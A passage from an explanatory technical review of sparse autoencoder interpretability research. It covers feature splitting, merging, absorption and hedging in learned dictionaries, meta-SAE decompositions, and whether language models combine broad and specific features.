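In a further test, 75% of the inputs had only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but some still failed, and no setting worked consistently. Sparsity cannot explain these failures, because by the calculation above, the sparsity penalty would average 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. An SAE that learned the diagonals had therefore stopped at a worse solution than the one available.

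Two sets of two features are also a special case because there are as many pairs as features, so merging requires no extra latents. With two sets of n features, each feature occurs in 1/n of the inputs and each pair in only 1/n². Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when n is large, unless particular pairs are strongly correlated, but they left testing this for future work.

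### Splitting without limit

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that with enough latents, there is an optimal dictionary with at most one active latent per input. If two latents with different directions fire on one input, a single latent pointing straight at that input would reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. For example, two latents with perpendicular unit-length directions and activations of 1 each could be replaced by one with an activation of about 1.41. Inputs can share a latent in this dictionary only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's constant vector b_dec. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of thirty latents on data arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

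If nine coloured shapes vary only in overall strength, they lie on nine rays. If colour and shape vary in strength independently, each ratio of their strengths has its own ray, and splitting can continue until each data point has its own latent. This counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, at least for an SAE trained with an L1 penalty. The unlimited dictionary they imagined would describe individual data points, and we could learn little from its latents about which features the network uses.

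At moderate widths, the same theory implies that an SAE can keep independent features it has found, such as "blue" and "square", even though a dictionary with additional merged latents would score better. Dorrell derives a condition that the latents of any locally optimal dictionary (one that no small change improves) must meet. Two sparse, independent features meet it whatever the angle between their directions, because each takes its full range of values while the other is absent. Parent and child features fail it unless their directions coincide. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in a real SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations on text like the training data, but some on French, German and computer code. Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum, and it does not show that a latent matches a feature of the network.

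A stronger penalty can also stop the splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on a 64-neuron network that had learned three small logic tasks. The number of features counted kept growing with dictionary width under a weak penalty but levelled off under a stronger one. Dorrell's theory accounts for this, since a stronger penalty leaves small details out of the reconstruction, and adding a latent for them no longer lowers the loss. However, a stable count does not rule out merged latents, and Till's argument implies that a strong penalty encourages merging.

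Trained SAEs may also fail to reach the optimum these arguments describe. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features, where the theory predicts merging in the simplest case. None merged the features or recovered the full set. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions had a median best cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, so they don't show how common this outcome is.

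### Stitching dictionaries together

Splitting and merging concern information that a narrow dictionary already has, but a wider one may also contain information that the narrow one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of information separately in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

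Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from one trained SAE into another. If adding a latent from the wider SAE reduces the narrower one's reconstruction error, they call it a novel latent because it contributes new information. If the error increases, they call it a reconstruction latent. The narrower SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. A reconstruction latent can instead replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE.

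Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by decoder direction. They called a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the narrower dictionary was below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7 for eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, they set it at 0.4. They chose both values after examining how cosine similarity related to the change in error.

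When dictionary width increased from 768 to 1,536, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents (657) were novel. One of them fired on "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its closest counterpart in the narrower dictionary. Where this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice the increase in the wider SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. When the two dictionaries were equally wide, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so random differences between training runs probably don't explain so many novel latents.

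Leask and colleagues then moved in small steps through dictionaries of increasing size, from 768 to 12,288 latents. At each size, they first added the novel latents, which increased L0, and then swapped groups of reconstruction latents, which usually reduced it. They report that both steps improved reconstruction on average, but note in an appendix that individual swaps generally made it worse. Overall, L0 rose from 35 to 42 by width 3,072 and then stayed between 42 and 44, so latents representing other things offset any reduction from merging.

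Some reconstruction latents jointly replaced a single broad latent, which is ordinary splitting. Others were close to several latents in the narrower dictionary, as one would expect of merged latents. The cosine threshold of 0.7 affects how many merged latents the method can find. A latent that merges two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold. One that merges three equally has a cosine of 0.577 with each, so it would count as novel even though the narrower dictionary already had all its parts. Its effect on the error would reveal the mistake, but the method sorts latents by cosine alone.

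A latent's decoder direction also doesn't show which inputs it fires on. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. In their model of a pure split, a broad latent divides into several that keep its direction but fire on separate inputs. If it divides into four equal parts, each part has a decoder cosine of 1 with the broad latent but an activation similarity of only 0.5. For the GPT-2 dictionaries of widths 768 and 1,536, however, Leask and colleagues found that decoder cosine and activation similarity agreed closely at cosines above 0.5, with an R² of 0.87. This supports their matches between similar latents but is weaker evidence about the latents they classed as novel.

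### Breaking Einstein into parts

Their second method tests directly whether latents are combinations. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. It rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. If a dictionary contains "blue square", "blue circle" and "red square", a meta-SAE can learn "blue" and "square" once and reuse them.

Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

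To test more than selected examples, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. The model was then given the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had to pick that latent from five options. On 1,000 randomly chosen latents it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough. For example, a latent for Einstein is much easier to tell apart from one for closing brackets than from one for Max Planck.

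The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from a dictionary of similar size and retraining the encoder made its reconstruction only slightly worse. Latents in the wide dictionary therefore share much of their structure with combinations of latents in a narrow one.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, which is well above chance. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, and a trained meta-SAE would not bring that figure close to 55%. But the figure can be high even when latents do not merge independent features. If hundreds of latents for "the" share a "the" direction and otherwise differ in ways unrelated to subject, one meta-latent will still explain part of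 each of them.

The other 44.53% could reflect a poor fit, since four meta-latents may be too few for some directions, or it could be what is specific to each latent. Other people were famous German-speaking scientists, so a network that stores facts about Einstein in particular needs something beyond those shared properties. In that case, the Einstein latent would be a specific feature whose direction includes those of several broader ones. A blue square is different because nothing remains after subtracting blue and square. An average over all latents cannot show how many are like Einstein and how many are like blue squares. The meta-latents may also be merged, since the meta-SAE also limits how many can be active.

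Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that a latent for Einstein may be worthwhile, but regards easily decomposed latents as a problem in general. He trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%. Scores for predicting a latent's activity from its written description rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Results on Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but those SAEs had not finished training.

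In his examples, the new latents split the uses of a word, so a latent for "too" became one for "excessively" and another for "also". This is useful, but it makes latents narrower and does not split a combination like "blue square" into its parts. The strongest penalty he tried increased the correlations between latents, possibly because it forced apart directions that share structure.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a second meta-SAE experiment, which involved Bussmann and Nanda from the original study. It compared a standard SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the rest during training. At the largest dictionary width, meta-SAEs with four active meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the standard SAE's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. The explained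 share rose with width for the standard SAE but stayed about the same for the Matryoshka SAE. Some of the shared structure therefore depends on the training method. The remaining 42% could reflect how the network arranges its features, or merging that Matryoshka training does not prevent.

### Does the network need so many features?

The number of latents an SAE learns for a direction can depend on its training objective, so splitting in a wide dictionary does not necessarily show that the network has many specific features. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes an example from Braun and colleagues. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which the activations vary strongly, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output and reconstruct later layers had two. Disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed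 the network's output. Squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing any large variation in the activations, whether or not later layers respond to it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made a broader comparison on a language model with 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes, and their directions indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting features instead of finding new ones. The researchers also broke the network's weight matrices into simple parts, using a method that keeps the number of parts that matter on each input as small as possible. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied by a factor of eight.

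The second method is designed to discourage splitting. During training, an adversary switches the parts marked as unimportant on or off in any combination, and the network's output must stay the same. If one mechanism were divided into many narrow copies, each marked as important on only a few inputs, switching several on together would make the layer's output too large and violate this requirement. Transcoder training includes no such test, because unused latents are off.

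The steady count shows that this network can be decomposed without the count growing with width. It doesn't give the number of features, because a part of a weight matrix is a piece of computation that can act on many features. For instance, an "existential verb" part can act on every verb of that kind, whether or not the activations represent those verbs with a shared direction.

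## Why a broad feature stops firing where a specific one does

The term absorption comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which reports that where a parent latent doesn't fire, a child latent has taken over its direction and fires instead. Unlike merging independent features, such as blue and square, which usually requires extra latents for the combinations, absorption can lower the sparsity penalty even in a dictionary with only one latent each for the parent and child.

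### A parent and a child in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues used a toy model with four features whose directions are perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature has strength 1 when present. In the first version, the features occurred independently, one on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and an SAE with four latents recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, so that it still occurred on 5% of inputs but only where the parent was also present. The parent's latent no longer fired on those inputs, and the decoder direction of the child's latent combined both features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

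Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's. As in the earlier example of punctuation and commas, the parent's latent reads along p − c, so the two contributions cancel when both features are present, and the child's latent reconstructs p + c by itself. The table compares this solution with separate latents, where every decoder direction has length one in both cases.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents (parent, child) | Absorption (parent, child) |
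|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, so they differ only in sparsity. Absorption lowers L0 by 17% and L1 by 10%. L1 falls by less because a unit-length direction needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct p + c.

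Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty also falls steadily between the two solutions. The parent's latent has encoder direction p − δc and decoder direction p, while the child's has encoder direction c and decoder direction c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When parent and child occur together, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's has activation 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ. If the pair occurs in a share q of inputs, the average L1 falls by qδ.

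The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of √2, so its L1 ends at 0.25. With the length fixed at one, L1 ends at 0.271 but still falls steadily, because the two activations on the pair add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which drops from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can therefore move from separate latents to absorption in small steps. L0 doesn't change until δ reaches 1 and the parent's latent switches off.

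The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular and always have strength 1, that the child never occurs without the parent, that the SAE has no bias terms, and that its other latents reconstruct everything else perfectly. It compares only SAEs within this one family, so it shows that absorption is better than separate latents but does not rule out a third arrangement that is better than both.

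Absorption depends on the child occurring only with the parent. Moving part of p into the child's latent lowers the parent's activation wherever the child fires. If the child sometimes occurred alone, the parent's activation there would have to be negative, which a ReLU does not allow. Dorrell's condition for locally optimal dictionaries supports the same conclusion without restricting the SAE to one family. It implies that no optimal latent is active only when another latent is active. The absorbed pair meets this condition because each latent fires while the other is off. Dorrell's result concerns an idealised dictionary in which no encoder constrains the activations.

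In other toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues relaxed the strict dependence. When 5% of the child's occurrences lacked the parent, the parent's latent still fired on the pair, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 on a pair of normal strength and switched off when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The researchers call this weakening partial absorption. An SAE that has no L1 penalty and instead keeps only the largest activations in each batch also absorbed the parent. Using one latent for the pair lets such an SAE use another latent for something else.

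In the main toy model, the parent's latent fails to fire on a fifth of the parent's occurrences, and each additional child with its own latent can increase that fraction. For punctuation, the parent's latent could miss every occurrence, because every punctuation mark is a specific mark, such as a comma or a period. If an SAE had a latent for each mark and all of them absorbed the punctuation direction, a separate punctuation latent would never fire, and feature splitting would be a case of complete absorption.

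### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

Finding these gaps in a language model requires a broad feature whose instances are already known. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe.

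They scored these latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of instances on which it fires). F1 varied widely between SAEs, and the letter latents scored below the probes in every SAE.

One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a "starts with S" latent with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on the token "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

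To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers ablated one latent at a time by setting it to zero. They measured how much this changed the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. To check whether the "short" latent mattered for some other reason, they removed the S probe's direction from it and ablated what was left, and the large effect disappeared.

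The model's answer therefore depended on a direction for the letter S that the probe had learned from many words. For "short", the dictionary had stored that direction inside a latent for the word, so someone who read only the names of the active latents would have found "short" but no feature for the letter.

### How often absorption occurs

A failure on a single word could be due to chance, so Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. They first find the main latents for a letter. A letter can have more than one. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, which is ordinary splitting and easy to recognise. They therefore add latents to a sparse probe, a classifier that uses only a few latents, as long as each addition raises F1 by more than 0.03.

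They then take the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. For each word they estimate the ablation effect of every latent. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

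The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. They think any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would work, as would any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones (those with a lower L0). Both trends fit the toy model, since a wider SAE has more specific latents that can absorb a broad direction, and training for greater sparsity increases the benefit of turning the broad latent off.

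At a low L0, the letter latents were precise but missed many words. Raising L0 let them catch more words but also made them fire on wrong ones. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. No single L0 was best for every broad feature, even within this narrow task, since rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0. The letters most affected by absorption also differed between SAEs.

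All of this evidence comes from spelling. First letters have exact labels, and the specific features under them are mostly for single words, so the rates may not carry over to broad features such as one for physics text. The measure also works only in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because around layer 18 the model moves the letter information from the word's position to the position where it produces its answer. After that, ablating latents at the word has little effect.

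Within those layers, the rate probably understates absorption because it excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. But a latent can miss instances for other reasons, so low recall alone does not show how much absorption there is.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific latents to absorb a broad direction, but it can mix correlated features into one latent, an error called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE has too few latents for a set of correlated features. The simplest example in the paper has one latent and two features, again a parent on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%. A latent that represented only the parent would be most useful to a reader, but the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of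 the child's direction as of the parent's.

The latent contains about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent because this mix minimizes the average squared error. Suppose the latent reads and writes along the same direction, of length one. If this is the parent's direction p, the squared error is 0 on the parent alone and 1 on the parent and child together, and averages 0.05 over all inputs. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards the child raises the first error to 0.05 but lowers the second to 0.55. Inputs with the parent alone are more common, but the error on them rises much less than it falls on inputs with both, so the average drops to 0.038, the lowest possible value. At this angle, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent.

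Increasing the sparsity penalty did not remove the mixture, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as a clean one would. In tests with two features that were not parent and child, a positive correlation again caused the latent to include some of the second feature, though a strong penalty prevented this. A negative correlation caused it to include a negative amount, which the penalty did not prevent. When the features were independent, the latent was clean, but the decoder's constant vector b_dec included the second feature at a strength equal to its frequency.

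Adding a second latent removed the mixing when the features were only correlated. A parent and child feature instead cause hedging in an SAE with one latent and absorption in an SAE with two. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts it, so some training methods try to make the two errors cancel.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE trained for the same length of time without the added latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but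 not its decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this hedging degree was much higher in SAEs with widths of 4,096 and below than in wider ones, but it never reached zero, even at the largest width of 65,536. In one SAE with 8,192 latents, the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The hedging degree probably also includes some ordinary splitting, since a latent that averaged several kinds of input would shift in the same way when one kind got its own latent.

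No choice of width avoids both hedging and absorption. Even very wide SAEs seem to lack latents for some features, so hedging can still occur. They also have many parent and child latents, so absorption can occur too. A single SAE can have both errors, for different features.

### Which description costs least

The strength of the penalty also determines whether a dictionary represents specific features. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the penalty strength at which representing only the broad feature gives a lower loss. The paper uses "absorption" for this outcome, in which the specific features merge into the broad feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues use the term for the reverse, where a specific feature absorbs the broad one.

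In their model, the children in a family share a parent direction v, and each child has the vector v + αrᵢ. The remainders rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets their size. An input with k children present is the sum of those k vectors. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. The table gives the loss for their two main descriptions and for a third that keeps broad and specific features separate.

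| Latents that fire | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One for each child, with the parent's direction included | 0 | λk |
| The parent only | α²k | λ + α²k |
| The parent, plus one for each child's remainder | 0 | λ(k + 1) |

The parent alone gives the lowest objective value when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten. The third description's objective value is always λ higher than the first's, so it is never the lowest.

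When only one child is present, the first description is penalized least, whatever the penalty. A comma is a single punctuation mark, so on this calculation its least penalized description is a comma latent that includes the punctuation direction. The calculation assumes that the dictionary has room for a latent for every child and that the parent never occurs without a child.

The researchers directly compared the costs of the first two descriptions on artificial data. The crossover came within about 5% of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had sixteen possible children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's remainders. Training can therefore produce a mix that the cost comparison doesn't favour.

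The evidence from a language model is weaker. The researchers took families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated a threshold for each family. Before testing SAEs on the small model Pythia-160m, they registered a prediction that families with higher thresholds would less often share one dominant latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the measured correlation was +0.41, and near zero after they controlled for family size.

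They then developed a second measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match a family's shared direction with how closely they match its members' own directions. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. However, they defined the shared direction differently at the two layers, and they estimated the threshold using family size instead of the number of children present at once. The results are better evidence that the dictionary has some family structure than that the formula is correct.

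Plascencia reports that a research agenda by Lionel Levine contains a proof for the toy model's case of one parent and one child. The best dictionary is the absorbed pair, with one latent for the parent and one for the direction of the sum of parent and child. The proof concerns an ideal dictionary that finds the best activations for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a single encoder.

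Trained SAEs may not reach this optimum. Plascencia found no merged features in 200 runs. He also trained 3,300 SAEs with a faster optimiser, covering all 165 planned settings, and again none merged the features or recovered the full set. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, far more crowded than in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, and even in the best setting fewer than 5% of the features had a closely matching latent. An SAE without a recognisable parent latent cannot show gaps in it, so these runs are weak evidence about absorption in SAEs whose latents do match features.

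Increasing the share of nested features also made little difference in Plascencia's runs. But nesting lowered the frequency of the child features from one input in 32 to one in 1,024, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

### Broad labels and missing instances

If a latent labelled "starts with S" is precise, a word on which it fires very probably starts with S, but the latent may still fail to fire on other words that start with S. These misses don't appear among its strongest examples, which include only inputs on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across levels of activation, which tests precision across the whole range but also leaves out inputs where the activation is zero.

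Finding the gaps requires a list of instances from another source, which is easy to get for first letters. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about uses such as detecting bias or deceptive behaviour, where people want a latent to fire on every case but have no complete list to check it against.

Absorption also makes the gaps systematic. A latent that fires on 98% of the words in a sample may miss the same common word every time, rather than a random 2%. The missed words depend on which more specific latents the dictionary contains, so they can't be predicted from the latent's label alone.

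The same problem can affect attempts to change a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because the latent they switched off does not supply the letter direction on an absorbed word. They did not test whether absorption was the cause.

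Hedging affects how strongly a latent fires. In the one-latent example, the latent fires at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.20 on the parent and child together, even though the parent is equally strong in both cases. A researcher could mistake the higher activation for a stronger instance of the broad feature. Adding the latent's direction to the model's activations would also add some of the child feature.

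Counting the inputs on which broad latents fire therefore tends to underestimate how often a network combines a broad feature with a specific one. An alternative is to measure how much of the broad direction each active latent contributes, whatever its label. Chanin and colleagues propose a version of their absorption rate that does this. It would work at every layer and could count partial absorption, but it still needs labelled examples to train a probe for the broad feature.

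## Whether the network itself combines broad and specific features

Bricken and colleagues found a hundred or more latents for "the" in one dictionary, which they had not expected from a one-layer model. They found similar families for "a", "of" and full stops. Separate features make sense for a word like "die", which is an article in German but concerns death or dice in English. But "the" has much the same function in physics as in mathematics, so it is less clear how representing it separately in each would help a network.

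### Two explanations for the latents

Bricken and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may represent "the" and physics separately, while the L1 penalty causes the SAE to merge them. A better training method could then recover the separate features from the same network. Alternatively, the network itself may have a distinct feature for each pair of word and subject, which the researchers thought was probably true to some extent. Both explanations can be true, each for different pairs.

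The labels of these latents may also be misleading. The latent for "the" in mathematical text fires most strongly on "the", but it also fires on "special" and "this" when a mathematical noun phrase follows. These words have little in common except what comes next, so the latent may represent one property, that a mathematical noun phrase is coming, rather than a pairing of a word with a topic. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in a one-layer model can be described by its effect on the next word as well as by the inputs that activate it.

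If the SAE is responsible for the merging, other tools should be able to separate the word from its context in the same activations. *Tokenized SAEs* adds a lookup table to an SAE, with one fixed vector for each token, so the SAE's latents only have to reconstruct the rest. On GPT-2 Small and the language model Pythia 1.4B, the table improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Across the layers of GPT-2 Small, training generally reached the same prediction loss about eight times faster.

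*Priors in Time* (2025) instead divides the activations into a part predictable from the preceding text and a remainder that is new at the current word. This separates slowly changing information, such as the topic, from information that changes with each word. The method also identified boundaries between events and correctly parsed garden-path sentences, whose beginnings suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Existing SAEs did poorly on these tasks.

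Both methods show that a useful split exists, but not that the network adds the two parts. A table of fixed vectors would help even if the network had a separate feature for "the" in each subject. Those features would still have an average, as the perpendicular vectors for coloured shapes did.

### Predictions that a sum cannot make

Bricken and colleagues argue that the network itself has pair features, based on how it makes predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e raised to each score. In a one-layer model, each feature adds a nearly fixed amount to each score. If "the" and physics are separate features, each score after "the" in a physics text is the sum of the two features' contributions.

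Suppose the vocabulary has only the words "photon", "table" and "emits". The feature for "the" adds 2 to the scores of the nouns, "photon" and "table". The feature for physics adds 2 to the scores of the physics words, "photon" and "emits". The table gives the scores, with the probabilities in brackets.

| Active features | photon | table | emits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (33%) | 0 (33%) | 0 (33%) |
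| "the" | 2 (47%) | 2 (47%) | 0 (6%) |
| Physics | 2 (47%) | 0 (6%) | 2 (47%) |
| Both | 4 (79%) | 2 (11%) | 2 (11%) |

When both features are active, "photon" is much more likely than when only one is, so a compositional code can already make fairly sharp predictions for the pair. But it cannot adjust those predictions independently. The score for "photon" is 2 above the score for "table" in every physics text, whether or not the current word is "the".

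Suppose that in real physics texts, "photon" follows "the" 95% of the time and the other two words share the rest equally. The score for "photon" has to be 3.64 above theirs, since e^3.64 is about 38. The network could get this by raising the physics feature's contribution to "photon" from 2 to 3.64. But "photon" would then have a probability of 82% at other places in physics texts, where the correct probability is 47%. Raising the contribution of "the" instead would make "photon" just as likely after "the" in a cookery book.

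A third feature that is active only for "the" in physics solves the problem by adding 1.64 to the score for "photon". This is an interaction as the additive test defines it, but in the scores instead of the activations. The network can keep its features for "the" and physics and add this one to them. A mixture of broad and specific features would therefore work as well as a purely local code, although Bricken and colleagues write that sharper predictions are possible only with a local code. Their argument does show that some pairs need a feature of their own, but only pairs whose best prediction differs from the sum need one.

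Where Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE also matters. They trained it on the neurons of the model's MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to the activations. The current word and the information that attention gathers from earlier words can also reach the output without passing through these neurons. The separate effects of "the" and physics can therefore take that direct route, while the neurons represent what the sum of those effects leaves out. As Bricken and colleagues note, an MLP is well placed to detect combinations of tokens. A high number of pair features there would not imply the same number elsewhere in the network.

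In a deep network, a later neuron can detect the combination of "the" and physics, just as a neuron can detect blue squares from separate neurons for blue and square. If that neuron adds 1.64 to the score for "photon", the network makes the sharper prediction even though the earlier layer represents "the" and physics as an exact sum.

The neuron that computes the combination is itself a pair feature, so the network still has a pair feature. An SAE trained on the earlier layer could find a compositional code, and an SAE trained on the neuron's layer could find latents for pairs. The argument from scores applies most strongly near the output, where the network has little nonlinear computation left. In the middle of a deep network, it gives no reason to expect one code over the other.

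### Animals as settings of a few variables

Both explanations assume that "the", physics or their combination is a feature that is usually absent. The network might instead use a small number of graded variables that are nearly always active. For example, suppose the first half of a network reads a written request for a picture of an animal and sets fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. The second half then draws the picture from those variables alone, so it can draw a giraffe without using the concept of a giraffe.

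An SAE trained on the second half might nevertheless find a latent for giraffes and another for elephants, and a larger SAE might add one for fat giraffes. The data contain many kinds of animal, each of which appears in few inputs, and the SAE can assign each kind a latent. This lowers the L1 penalty. If an animal's vector has length one and all fifty variables contribute to it equally, each variable has an activation of about 0.14 and their total penalty is 7.1, compared with 1 for a single giraffe latent.

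The latents would accurately describe the animals in the data but not the variables the network uses to draw them. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions about new animals. If a researcher sets the fifty variables to suitable values, the second half should be able to draw a unicorn, even if none appeared in training. A list of animal latents, such as giraffe and elephant, would give no reason to expect this.

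A language model does many unrelated tasks, though, and only a few at a time. It might track the height of an animal in one text, the mood of a Latin verb in another and the state of a computer program in a third. The variables for all its tasks would greatly outnumber the dimensions of its activations. One would therefore expect the variables to be dense within each task and the tasks to be sparse.

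The size of the dictionary limits how far the SAE can split the animals. A thousand animal latents take up 950 more places than fifty variables do, and the SAE needs those places for other subjects. A dictionary of moderate width may therefore find the variables, and a very wide one the animals. For a language model, the latents an SAE learns can't rule out either possibility on their own.

The network might also use both descriptions. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of informal online posts, Bushnaq imagines a language model with a thousand features for animals in a fifty-dimensional space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same space. Some of the model's circuits (small parts of its computation) read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal may cause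 an allergy. A circuit that stores facts about economic growth might also read the direction for size.

Adding the two sets of features together does not give the activation vector. Suppose an elephant's vector has length one and consists only of size at 0.8 and greyness at 0.6:

elephant = 0.8 size + 0.6 greyness

The elephant circuit reads 1 from this vector, the size circuit reads 0.8, and a greyness circuit reads 0.6. If a dictionary gives the three features these same values, its reconstruction is twice the elephant vector, because the size and greyness features together add a second copy. Halving the values corrects the reconstruction, but then none of them matches what its circuit reads.

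A network can have broad and specific features that are each readable along a direction, even though no single dictionary contains both with the right values. Bushnaq separates three assumptions that researchers often combine: that each feature is a single number, that each can be read off along a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of all the features. Based on his example, not on measurements of a trained network, he guesses that features can mostly be read along directions but that the other two assumptions are wrong.

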